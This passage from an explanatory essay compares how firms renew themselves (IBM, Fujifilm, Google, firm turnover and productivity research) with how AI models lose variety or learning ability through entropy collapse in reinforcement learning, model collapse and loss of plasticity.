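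The renewal was also expensive. Komori had expected demand for color film to fall by 10 percent a year, but it fell faster. In January 2006 the company announced that it would cut 5,000 jobs, a third of its imaging division, according to The Japan Times' *Fuji Photo plans to ax 5,000 jobs, reduce its film lineup* (2006). Space Daily reports that restructuring cost 42 billion yen between April and September 2006, when operating income was 51 billion yen.

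Kodak developed important digital technology and entered the drug industry 20 years before Fujifilm bought its drug company, so Fujifilm's success and Kodak's failure don't show that only Fujifilm could learn. Vinokurova and Kapoor point out that Kodak followed several standard recommendations for renewal, including research in new fields, regular new products and acquisitions. Kodak's failure is strong evidence that these methods do not guarantee survival.

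### IBM's new businesses

IBM renewed itself after a crisis. Between 1986 and 1993, it took $28 billion in charges and cut 125,000 jobs, after avoiding layoffs for more than 70 years. In 1993 it appointed Lou Gerstner, the first outsider to run the company. *Dynamic Capabilities at IBM* (Harreld, O'Reilly and Tushman, 2007) quotes his view that IBM had "file drawers full of winning strategies" but could not carry them out. Services made up 27 percent of revenue when he arrived. By 2001, services and software together made up 58 percent.

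The company still had trouble starting new businesses. In September 1999, Gerstner learned that an IBM unit had dropped a promising project to meet its financial targets. An internal study then found 29 technologies and businesses that IBM had developed but failed to profit from. Snyder (2010), summarizing a later paper by Harreld, O'Reilly and Tushman, gives the example of the first commercial router, a device that directs traffic between computer networks. IBM developed it, but Cisco came to dominate the market. According to the study, the causes were rewards for short-term results, attention to existing customers and products, and pressure to keep raising profits and earnings per share. These practices had also made IBM good at running its mature businesses.

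IBM responded in 2000 with a program called Emerging Business Opportunities. A new business usually stayed inside an existing division, but a senior corporate executive also oversaw it and protected its money from the division's budget cuts. At first IBM judged it by milestones, such as winning trial customers, instead of by profit. Once the new business had a clear strategy and real customers, it became part of the division's ordinary operations.

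IBM also changed who ran new businesses. It used to choose young managers because they were less attached to the company's habits, but many failed because they couldn't get help from other departments. Under the program, IBM appointed experienced managers with strong connections inside the company. Senior managers learned that they would have to run a new business to reach the top.

The new businesses added $15.2 billion to IBM's revenue between 2000 and 2005, an increase of 19 percent, compared with 9 percent from acquisitions. But total revenue rose only from about $88 billion to $91 billion over those years, partly because IBM sold its disk drive and personal computer businesses. The program mostly replaced revenue that IBM was losing or giving up. Harreld was also in charge of strategy at IBM, so the most detailed account of the program's success comes partly from someone responsible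 for it.

The improvement did not last. IT Jungle (2011) reports that from 2000 to 2010 IBM spent $58 billion on research and $107 billion on dividends and share buybacks. IBM then set out to raise its earnings per share from about $10 to $20 by 2015. Fox Business' *International Business Machines Corp's Biggest Failure in 2016 So Far* (2016) blames this plan for much of what followed. The internal study had warned against this kind of pressure.

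IBM's revenue fell year on year for 22 straight quarters before rising at the end of 2017 (Vanian, 2018, *IBM Ends 22 Straight Quarters of Declining Revenue*). The recovery ended within a year (Fortune, 2018, *IBM Stock Falls the Most in 4 Years After Quarterly Earnings Disappoint*). IBM has done better more recently, and in April 2026 it forecast revenue growth of more than 5 percent for the year (IBM, 2026, *Corporate news*).

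### Google after ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many commentators described Google as caught in the innovator's dilemma. Google's researchers had published the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. They had built a chatbot of their own, but the company had not released it to the public. Google had good reasons to wait. Early chatbots invented facts, and their direct answers cost more to produce than a page of links and left less room for advertisements.

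Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022 and announced a rival chatbot, Bard, two months later. In April 2023, Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. In 2024 it began putting AI-written summaries above many search results in the United States, and moved the team behind its chatbot, by then called Gemini, into the merged laboratory. In 2025 it added AI Mode, which answers searches as a chatbot would. Google thus developed its chatbot as a separate app and also built the same kind of product into its search engine, despite the risk to its advertising.

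Search revenue kept growing, from about $39.5 billion in the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, to $63.35 billion in the same quarter of 2026 (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). That was up 12 percent on the year before and 60 percent on 2022. The number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, and the Gemini app had 1 billion users. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ad clicks rose by 8 percent and the price per click by 4 percent, which together account for the 12 percent.

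Despite those results, chatbots may still have cost Google money. מנדזיצקי (2026), in *הכנסות גוגל זינקו ב-25%, אבל המניה צנחה ב-10%*, reports that AI Mode brings in less money, that cash flow was negative and that the shares fell about 10 percent after the results. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also had $1.08 trillion of spending commitments, some lasting beyond 2031. Net income fell 24 percent, but mainly because of losses on investments in other companies. Operating income rose 30 percent.

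Google's models also caught up with those of its rivals. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its overall index (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*), when only selected users had access to the model. In November, it ranked Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, third behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Neon matched Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task. Changes of rank within a few weeks depend mostly on who has just released a model, so neither result is much evidence about Google as an organization. It matters more that Google was competing for first place four years after people doubted it could respond.

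Google passes much of the test for a firm that has kept its ability to improve, because it improved quickly once it made a serious effort to adapt to the new conditions. "Equal effort" is hard to establish, since few newcomers could spend as much. It is also too early to say whether chatbots will earn as much as the searches they replace.

### How much the successes prove

Researchers choose cases of renewal after they know which firms survived. Suppose 200 firms each face the loss of their main business, and each has a 10 percent chance of surviving, whatever its managers do. About 20 will survive, and a researcher who studies only those will probably find some methods they share. To learn whether the methods helped, the researcher would also have to count the firms, such as Kodak, that used them and failed.

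Forecasts avoid this problem, but a prominent one turned out badly. In June 2016, O'Reilly and Tushman, in *Why IBM Will Soar While Apple Stumbles*, expected IBM to do better than Apple. IBM's revenue was still falling more than a year later, and Apple became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Even describing a firm's current position can be difficult. In 2004, around the time Kodak became a market leader in digital cameras, O'Reilly and Tushman wrote that it hadn't managed the move to them.

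The cases of IBM, Fujifilm and Google weaken the claim that renewal always needs a crisis or a new leader. IBM had both in 1993, but it was profitable again by the time it started its program for new businesses. Fujifilm began its main restructuring before it was in financial trouble, and Google kept the same chief executive throughout. Still, something made the problem hard to ignore in each case. At IBM it was the cancellation that angered Gerstner, at Fujifilm it was falling film sales, and at Google it was the success of ChatGPT. An organization that improves only after such a shock can still explore, but its ordinary routines don't use that ability enough.

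Money gives an established firm time to try several things, including some that fail. Google could pay for new models and data centers out of its advertising profits, whereas most start-ups can afford only one serious attempt. Some firms may therefore have renewed themselves without being especially good at managing change. But money alone was not enough for Kodak, which had a market value of more than $26 billion in 1996.

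A firm that has learned how to renew itself should be able to do it more than once. IBM has the best record. It moved from punched cards to computers in the 1950s and from hardware to services in the 1990s, but it nearly failed before the second change and stagnated for years after it. Fujifilm had to restructure again in 2018, announcing 10,000 job cuts at Fuji Xerox as demand for photocopying fell. Fujifilm then made record profits during the pandemic, according to ABC News' *Fujifilm finds new niches, record profits amid pandemic*. By then, Komori had led the company for 20 years.

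## Firm turnover

An economy can keep improving even if its firms eventually stop, because new firms can take over from old ones. The economist Joseph Schumpeter named this process creative destruction in 1942. New products and methods make the economy richer, but they destroy older products and many of the firms and jobs that depended on them.

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt turned this idea into a mathematical model in 1992. In its simplest form, one firm makes the best version of a product and earns monopoly profits from it. Other firms do research until one improves on the leader's version, takes over the market, and earns the profits until another firm replaces it. The leader does no research because of the replacement effect.

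Suppose each innovation raises productivity by 10 percent, and there is a 20 percent chance of one each year. Productivity then grows by about 1.9 percent a year as long as research continues, although no firm in this economy improves its own product.

The prospect of being replaced also limits how much research firms do. If the leader earns a profit of π a year, the interest rate is r and the yearly chance of replacement is λ, then becoming the leader is worth

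V = π / (r + λ)

With a profit of $10 million, an interest rate of 5 percent and a 20 percent chance of replacement, the lead is worth $40 million, compared with $200 million if the leader could keep it forever. More research raises the chance of replacement, which lowers the lead's value until further research is no longer worth its cost. The resulting amount of research may be too low for society, because later innovators build on earlier work without paying for it, or too high, because part of an innovator's gain is profit taken from the previous leader.

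Aghion and Howitt shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for this theory. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025), the other half went to Joel Mokyr for identifying the conditions needed for sustained growth through technological progress.

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, found good evidence that innovation helps some firms at the expense of others. They estimated the value of US patents granted between 1926 and 2010 from how each firm's share price moved when it received one. When the value of a firm's patents rose by one standard deviation, the firm grew by an extra 2.5 to 4.6 percent over five years. When its competitors' patents rose in value by one standard deviation and its own did not, it grew by 2.7 to 5.1 percent less over the same period.

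### Splitting up productivity growth

To measure how much turnover contributes to growth, economists divide the rise in an industry's productivity into parts. Suppose an industry starts with bakeries A, B and C. Later C closes and D opens.

| Bakery | Share of workers | Output per worker | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, then 50% | 100, then 110 | 0.5 × (110 − 100) = 5 |
| B | 30%, then 40% | 120, then 120 | 0.1 × (120 − 100) = 2 |
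| C | 20%, then closed | 70 | 0.2 × (100 − 70) = 6 |
| D | Not yet open, then 10% | 120 | 0.1 × (120 − 100) = 2 |
| Industry | 100% | 100, then 115 | 15 |

Only A became more productive, which accounts for 5 of the 15 points. Another 2 points come from the shift of workers to B, which was already better than average, and 8 come from C's exit and D's entry. If a bakery's share and productivity both changed, the calculation would need an extra "cross" term for the two changes together.

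Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, applied this method to US manufacturing plants from 1977 to 1987. Output relative to labor, capital and materials combined rose by about 10 percent. Improvement within continuing plants accounted for 48 percent of the rise, and entry and exit accounted for 26 percent. The cross term added 34 percent, because plants that improved also tended to expand, while shifts in share subtracted 8 percent. Under a second method, which is less sensitive to errors in the data, improvement within plants accounted for 65 percent, shifts in share for 10 percent, and entry and exit for 25 percent.

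Plants that closed were less productive than those that continued, and new plants improved after they opened. The surviving plants that had opened between 1972 and 1977 were about 2 percent less productive than other continuing plants in 1977, but about 2 percent more productive by 1987.

Entry and exit mattered far more in retail. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan's *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* found that entry and exit accounted for virtually all the growth in output per worker in the 1990s. The stores that closed, many of them single independent shops, were much less productive than the new ones, many of which belonged to national chains.

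### Growth from established firms

*How Destructive is Innovation?* (Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, 2016) covers almost the whole US private sector from 1983 to 2013 and attributes most growth to incumbents. It counts a firm as an entrant for its first five years.

Garcia-Macia and colleagues could not observe innovations directly, so they inferred them from changes in employment. In a 2017 presentation, they used aircraft to illustrate the difference between a firm improving its own product and creative destruction, in which a firm takes over a competitor's product. Boeing's 777 improved on its own 747 but also competed with Airbus's A340. A firm that takes over a competitor's product gains many jobs at once, and the competitor loses many. A firm that improves its own product usually grows only a little. Firms that grew to less than three times their size in five years created about a third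 of new jobs, which is too many for creative destruction to explain most growth.

| Source of US productivity growth | 1983–93 | 1993–2003 | 2003–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents improving their own products | 59.1% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| Incumbents taking over other firms' products | 8.4% | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| Entrants taking over other firms' products | 19.1% | 14.4% | 16.1% |
| Entrants adding new products | 13.4% | 8.6% | 4.6% |

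These figures differ from the retail results partly because Foster and colleagues counted stores and plants, whereas Garcia-Macia and colleagues counted firms. When Walmart opens a store and a local shop closes, the store count records an entry and an exit, while the firm count records an established firm expanding. The choice of industries does not explain the difference, because Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2015), an earlier version of the paper that covered only manufacturing, also attributed most growth to incumbents.

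The share of productivity growth attributed to entry and exit also depends on the length of the period studied. In US manufacturing, plants opened within the past ten years employed 26 percent of workers, while those opened within the past year employed only 1 percent. The share also varies with the state of the economy. Foster and colleagues attributed 14 percent of manufacturing productivity growth to entry and exit in the strong years from 1982 to 1987, but 35 percent from 1987 to 1992.

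Economists also disagree about what to compare new firms with. In the bakery example, D gets credit for being better than the industry's starting average of 100, but by the time it opened, A and B averaged about 114. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition with Entry and Exit* argues that the usual methods mismeasure the effects of entry and exit. It instead compares entering and exiting firms with the surviving firms at the same date. D's contribution would then fall from 2 points to about 0.6, and that of C's exit would rise from 6 to 7.5. In Slovenian manufacturing, the errors amounted to as much as 10 percentage points of productivity growth over the five years from 1995 to 2000.

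The largest uncertainty in Garcia-Macia and colleagues' estimates comes from using job data to infer innovation. When they adjusted the job data using productivity figures from manufacturing, the share of growth from creative destruction in 2003–13 rose from 23 to 49 percent, and the share from firms improving their own products fell from 73 to 41 percent. When they used yearly job changes instead of five-year ones, creative destruction accounted for only 11 percent of growth.

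Even 41 percent contradicts the claim that established firms in general stop improving. But improving an existing product is mostly exploitation, so the result fits the evidence that older firms stay closer to their past work. The result also doesn't show how much effort the improvements took, or how well the same firms would do on a new problem.

Many of these incumbents were also fairly young. In the estimates based on yearly data, firms more than 15 years old produced 51 percent of growth in 2003–13. Such firms employ most American workers, so they probably contributed less growth per worker than younger firms.

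As technology changed faster in the computer and communications industry, the industry's productivity growth rose from about 12 percent a year in 1983–93 to 26 percent in 1993–2003, and the share of that growth from creative destruction rose from 17 to 36 percent. Both fell in the following decade. Garcia-Macia and colleagues warn that their method may work poorly for an industry whose growth changes this much. Still, the pattern fits Christensen's observation that incumbents can be good at refining a product and lose to newcomers when the market changes.

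### When markets remove the wrong firms

Turnover works less well if the firms that fail would have become better than the ones that survive. While the furniture shop was moving from one peak to a higher one, it would do worse than a competitor that had stayed where it was, and it might fail just before it would have overtaken that competitor.

In *Myopia of Selection*, Levinthal and Posen (2007) simulated this problem with 200 firms on an NK landscape. Each firm had 20 choices, divided equally between two areas such as research and marketing. Its chance of surviving each period depended on how its current fitness compared with the best firm's. Levinthal and Posen compared four ways of searching, which all led to the same average fitness, 0.69, when no firms failed.

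| How the firms searched | Survivors that were not among the best firms in the long run |
|---|---|
| They checked each change in advance for its effect on the whole firm | 65% |
| Two departments searched at once, and each checked changes only for itself | 66% |
| They had to put each change into practice to learn whether it helped | 71% |
| One department searched first, and the other began in period 30 | 77% |

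These error rates come from a version in which about 95 percent of the firms failed. If ten firms survived, for example, Levinthal and Posen checked how many were among the ten that would have been best at the end if none had failed. Selection did much better than choosing survivors at random, which would have been wrong about 95 percent of the time, but it still removed most of the firms with the best long-term prospects.

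Selection errors were most common when one department searched first, because early success was a weak predictor of later success. Once the second department began to make changes, much of what the first had learned became obsolete. The correlation between a firm's fitness in period 15 and its final fitness was only 0.27, compared with 0.52 for firms that checked in advance how changes would affect the whole firm.

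Firms that improve steadily are more likely to survive than equally good firms that improve unevenly. Levinthal and Posen simulated competition between equal numbers of two types of firm. One type assessed how a change would affect the whole firm before making it, and the other had to try the change to find out. The first type made up 63 percent of the survivors, even though both types would have done equally well without selection.

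Judging firms on their past 20 periods instead of only the current one increased the errors for three of the four ways of searching. When a firm is improving steadily, its old results are a worse guide to its future than its latest ones. Errors also increased when firms were judged only once, in period 15, which resembles a venture capitalist's decision about whether to keep funding a start-up.

Selection made fewer errors when it was weaker, but this doesn't mean that weak selection was better at identifying good firms. When about half the firms survived, the error rate for firms that tried changes in practice was about 40 percent, but choosing half the firms at random would be wrong only about half the time.

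The simulation had no new entrants and an unchanging landscape, so its error rates are not estimates for real markets. New firms could reduce the harm from these errors by discovering what a failed firm was about to find. But Levinthal and Posen point out that some of a firm's knowledge may disappear when it fails.

### Fewer new firms

The flow of new firms in the United States weakened after the 1980s. According to Garcia-Macia and colleagues, firms less than five years old had 23.5 percent of private employment in 1983–93 and 15.5 percent in 2003–13. Productivity growth fell from 1.66 to 1.32 percent a year between those decades. In their model, incumbents improving their own products contributed about the same amount to growth in both decades, 0.98 percentage points in the first and 0.96 in the second. The contribution from creative destruction fell from 0.46 to 0.30 points, and that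 from new products from 0.22 to 0.06.

The model therefore attributes almost the whole slowdown to less creative destruction and fewer new products. But it estimates innovation by new firms from their share of jobs, so any fall in that share counts as less innovation, whatever the cause. New firms might have stayed small because they found it harder to borrow money or attract customers.

The shift toward firms improving their own products may be a concern, because it lowers growth in Jo and Kim's (2026) model. The shift is away from creative destruction, in which a firm enters a new product market and has to learn technology that other firms developed. Creative destruction contributes more to growth in the model than improvements to a firm's existing products do. Data on US firms supported the model's predictions.

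The decline in new firms may have partly reversed. According to the US Census Bureau, applications to start a business rose from about 3.5 million in 2019 to about 5.5 million in 2023. Most applications never lead to a firm with employees, so the rise is weak evidence that incumbents face more competition.

Even a real surge in start-ups might take years to raise productivity. *Chaos Before Order* (Cunningham, Pabilonia and colleagues, 2022) examines the hypothesis that a wave of new firms first brings experimentation, when the gap between the best and worst firms widens and average productivity may grow more slowly. Under this hypothesis, faster growth comes later, when the unsuccessful firms close.

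### What turnover requires

Turnover can make up for the rigidity of individual firms only if many firms try different things. Suppose each firm's attempt to find a better product has a 2 percent chance of success. If 100 firms make independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87 percent. If they all copy the same design, it is only 2 percent. The disk drive industry kept improving even though most of its many entrants failed.

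Knowledge also has to outlive the firm that discovered it. In the Aghion-Howitt model, each newcomer starts from the best existing product, so ten improvements of 10 percent make productivity 2.6 times as high. If every newcomer had to start from the beginning, productivity would never get more than 10 percent above its original level. In real economies, knowledge passes between firms through patents, published research, products that competitors can take apart, and employees who leave, such as the founders of Conner. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) notes that for most of history, important discoveries sometimes improved people's lives, but growth always stopped eventually. Mokyr argues that this happened because people often knew that a method worked but not why, which made it hard to build on.

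Finally, someone outside the firm has to judge whether it has succeeded. Customers who spend their own money can reject a product even if everyone at the firm believes in it. March's simulated organization declined in a changing world partly because it had no such outside test. A government can weaken the test by protecting a failing firm from competitors, as the interest groups in Olson's theory want. The firm then stays in business and keeps workers and money that a better firm could use.

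## AI models trained on their own outputs

A firm's customers can reject a product that everyone at the firm believes in. An AI model that learns from its own outputs needs a similar check, such as a program that marks its answers or text written by people. Without one, each round of training can only repeat or distort what the model already produces. The model's outputs can still become less varied, or the model slower to learn, when such a check exists. Researchers have described three separate problems of this kind: policy entropy collapse, model collapse and loss of plasticity.

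### Policy entropy collapse

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then picking one at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem several times and a program checks each answer. Training then makes the choices that led to correct answers more likely. Policy entropy measures how widely the model spreads its choices. If pᵢ is the probability of option i, then

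H = −Σ pᵢ × ln pᵢ

Entropy is 0.69 when two options are equally likely, and zero when the model always picks the same one.

Suppose a model solves geometry problems either by algebra or by drawing an extra line, and at first uses each method half the time. Only algebra works on the problems in its training set, and each round of training triples the odds that the model uses it.

| Rounds of training | Chance of using algebra | Policy entropy | Chance that eight attempts include the other method |
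|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 99.6% |
| 1 | 75% | 0.56 | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.33 | 57% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 0.15 | 25% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 0.07 | 9% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 0.01 | 1% |

The success rate rises by 25 points in the first round and by about 2 in the fourth. Relying on algebra does no harm as long as it keeps working. But suppose the model is then given problems that only the other method can solve. Before training, eight attempts would almost always have included that method. After six rounds, only about one in 90 sets of eight does. Training can't reward a method that the model never tries, so exploitation crowds out exploration, much as it does in the architecture office that never opens program B.

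Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found this pattern across many training runs in which nobody acted to protect entropy. Entropy fell sharply early in training, and performance then leveled off. They fitted the relationship

R = −a × e^H + b

where R is performance and a and b are constants. The term e^H is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. If a is 10 and b is 60, for example, a model choosing between two such options scores 40. It can reach at most 50, when only one option is left. On this account, the model pays for its gains with entropy, and they stop when the entropy runs out.

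Cui and colleagues also worked out why entropy falls. Rewarding a choice that was already likely lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare one raises it. During training, the likely choices usually did better than average, so entropy kept falling.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a collapse in a small model learning to answer questions by searching for information. Its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices were, fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. The model's attempts at each question became alike and earned similar rewards. The training method relies on differences between attempts, so the model had almost nothing left to learn from. The run didn't crash, but further training only narrowed the model's choices.

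Verma tried to prevent the collapse by rewarding the model for varying its choices. A small bonus failed to stop the collapse, and a large one made the model produce incoherent text. No fixed bonus worked throughout training because the pressure toward collapse kept changing. The collapse resembles Levinthal and March's competency trap, and the incoherence resembles their failure trap.

Cui and colleagues instead proposed limiting the few updates that reduce entropy most. Their Clip-Cov method skips some of these updates, while KL-Cov penalizes large changes to the tokens involved. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the verl training software, gives results on seven math benchmarks. KL-Cov raised the average score from 38.6 to 40.6 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and from 45.8 to 52.2 percent for one with 32 billion. Clip-Cov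 raised the scores slightly less.

With Clip-Cov, the entropy of Verma's search model settled at about 0.73, then drifted down to about 0.64 by step 750. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on one set of questions and 5.6 on another, so a model can keep learning while its entropy slowly falls.

These methods can also fail. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a Clip-Cov run in which accuracy on a set of 500 math problems fell from 60.8 percent at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent at step 4,000 and never recovered. Nearly every attempt was failing by then, so the model had little to learn from. In the same experiments, another training method drove entropy close to zero early on, but the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it still scored 71 percent on those problems, not far below the best score of 77.2. Low entropy is a warning sign, but not proof that a model has stopped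 improving.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that RLVR only makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach. They measured this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

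Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems on 2 percent of its attempts. It solves about two problems with one attempt at each, and about 99 with 256 attempts at each. Suppose that after training it always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one good answer, but with 256 attempts at each problem it solves about 39 fewer than before.

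Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this in math, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when allowed a few attempts at each, but the original base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. In one run, the success rate on single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. On one math benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem.

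Yue and colleagues read one base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved on a grade-school math benchmark. For 24 of them, at least one solution used valid reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. Lost entropy explained only part of the gap between the base and trained models, because the gap remained when the researchers made the trained model's choices as random as the base model's. Training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions did increase the number of problems it could solve.

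Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) replied in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a fall in the number of solvable problems can hide real gains. They tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of these became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable.

They blame training that continues on problems the model can already solve. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of eight, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it keeps narrowing the model's choices. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, the average single-attempt success rate on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

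Some of the newly solved problems may have been luck. A model that succeeds once in 500 attempts has about a 60 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row, so it can look unable to solve a problem it occasionally solves. A second experiment is better evidence. Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. Training could then only make the wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for answers the model had not tried. On difficult benchmarks, pass@256 rose above the base model's.

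They turned this into a remedy that gives most weight to problems the model has not yet solved. It matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, which none of the three other training methods did. But here too, exploration came with a lower success rate on single attempts than a standard method achieved, for example 37.1 instead of 39.6 percent on a set of olympiad problems.

Longer training might sometimes help. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that prolonged training can move from exploiting common solutions to making rare successful ones more likely. Chen and colleagues found that longer training did harm, but their model trained on the same roughly 7,500 problems 20 times. New and harder problems probably matter more than the number of training steps.

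The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that it mostly sharpened existing abilities when the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions. When reinforcement learning was applied directly to a model trained only to predict text, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32.

The newest results have not settled the dispute. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training. Its success rate on first attempts rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. Unlike the models Yue and colleagues studied, this one did not lose coverage. Bangera and Gupta still call the change sharpening, because the base model could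 already solve nearly all the problems and training hardly changed the model's internal representation of reasoning mistakes.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. During RLVR, models keep relying on what the base model had learned, so they improve mostly on easy problems. Training on hard problems can add abilities, but models then forget how to solve some easy ones. The gains are visible in subjects where models forget little, but forgetting hides the gains in subjects where they have trained heavily.

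RLVR can therefore add abilities, but the standard version favors solutions the model already finds. Yue, Chen, and Bangera and Gupta used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so their results don't establish a limit for the largest models. The loss of variety also isn't necessarily permanent, because developers can save the base model and start again from it, which a firm cannot do with its staff.

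### Model collapse

In RLVR, a program at least checks the answers. Model collapse is the loss of rare content and variety that happens when developers repeatedly train models on text from earlier models with too little outside correction. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in 2024. Their models' text became less diverse with each generation until it no longer resembled the original data.

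Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, explain the cause with a die. Suppose you roll a fair die ten times, then reweight it so that each number's chance equals its share of those rolls. There is a 73 percent chance that at least one number did not come up. The reweighted die can never roll a missing number, so repeating the process can never bring that number back.

Each repetition shrinks the variety by a tenth on average. The chance that two rolls differ falls from 83 percent for the original die to about 29 percent after ten rounds and about 10 percent after twenty. Larger samples slow the process but don't stop it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) gives the corresponding result for language models. A loop with no real data ends with a single outcome, and each outcome's chance of surviving equals its original probability, so common phrases are much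 more likely to survive than rare ones.

Real data prevents this by putting lost content back. Suppose each new die's odds are an equal mix of the original fair die's odds and the frequencies in the last ten rolls. Every number then keeps at least a 1 in 12 chance. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, cites proofs that two such policies work for generative models. One keeps a fixed share of real data in every round, and the other adds each round's new data to all the earlier data, real and synthetic.

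The share of outside data can even shrink toward zero, according to Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. If round s takes a share αₛ of its data from outside, the fraction of the model's initial error that remains after t rounds is

(1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × … × (1 − αₜ)

If successive rounds correct 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of the remaining error, only 1 percent of the original error is left after 99 rounds. If they correct 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of it is never corrected. This calculation leaves out new errors from random sampling, but it shows that the total amount of correction matters more than the share corrected in any one round.

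Human text is expensive and slow to produce, so researchers have also tried filtering the synthetic text. Mitchell trained an 8-billion-parameter model on its own documents for six generations, keeping 40 of the 80 documents it wrote in each. One version of the experiment kept documents at random, and another kept those with the least internal repetition. By the sixth generation, the filtered version used 30 percent more distinct words and 42 percent more distinct three-word phrases than the random version. The filter takes little compute because it needs no AI model, but it only slowed the loss of variety, and it doesn't check whether the text is true.

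A second AI model or a human can check the model's outputs for truth, but Mitchell cites a result by Yi and colleagues that a training loop with an imperfect checker drifts toward the checker's biases.

A similar collapse can occur without any retraining, when a model reads its own work online. Druck and Smith had AI models answer questions using web pages, turned some of the answers into articles, and added these to the pages the models read next. In 79.6 percent of 1,528 simulations, a model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. This did not happen without the added articles. Replacing just one page could start the collapse, partly because the models cited their own articles more often than other pages of similar quality. The simulations added no new pages by other writers, so collapse on the real internet should be slower, if it happens at all.

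Model collapse is close to what happened in March's simulation, where members copied the handbook until nobody had anything to add to it. As long as the loop stays closed, neither the model nor the organization can recover what it has lost, so both have lost the capacity to improve. Xie and Hu describe the damage as generally irreversible, which is true of a number missing from the die. But developers who have kept the original data can train a new model on it, and none of these experiments showed that a collapsed model learns more slowly from real text.

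Zenil and colleagues conclude more broadly that, to improve itself, a system needs a test whose result doesn't depend on its own evaluation, such as an experiment, a proof checker or a measurement of how well a machine works. A model that learned to reproduce its own text perfectly would stay the same. Errors in reproducing the text would change the model, but nothing would make the change an improvement. People don't have to run the test, because a machine that carried out its own experiments would still be getting correction from outside.

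So a loop needs outside correction to keep improving rather than drift, and that correction has to cover the right questions. In the geometry example, the program marked every answer correctly, but it could not correct the model for having stopped using one method.

### Loss of plasticity

Loss of plasticity is a neural network's declining ability to learn new tasks after long training on earlier ones. It can occur even if all the training data comes from outside the network. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues published experiments on long sequences of tasks, including one in which a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, then two others, and so on through thousands of pairs, using real photographs and labels. The network learned the early pairs well, but eventually did about as badly on new ones as a much simpler model.

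One remedy, continual backpropagation, resets units in the network that have become almost inactive to random starting values. Networks with these resets kept learning new tasks. The resets usually do little harm because a nearly inactive unit contributes little to what the network already does.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly it learned.

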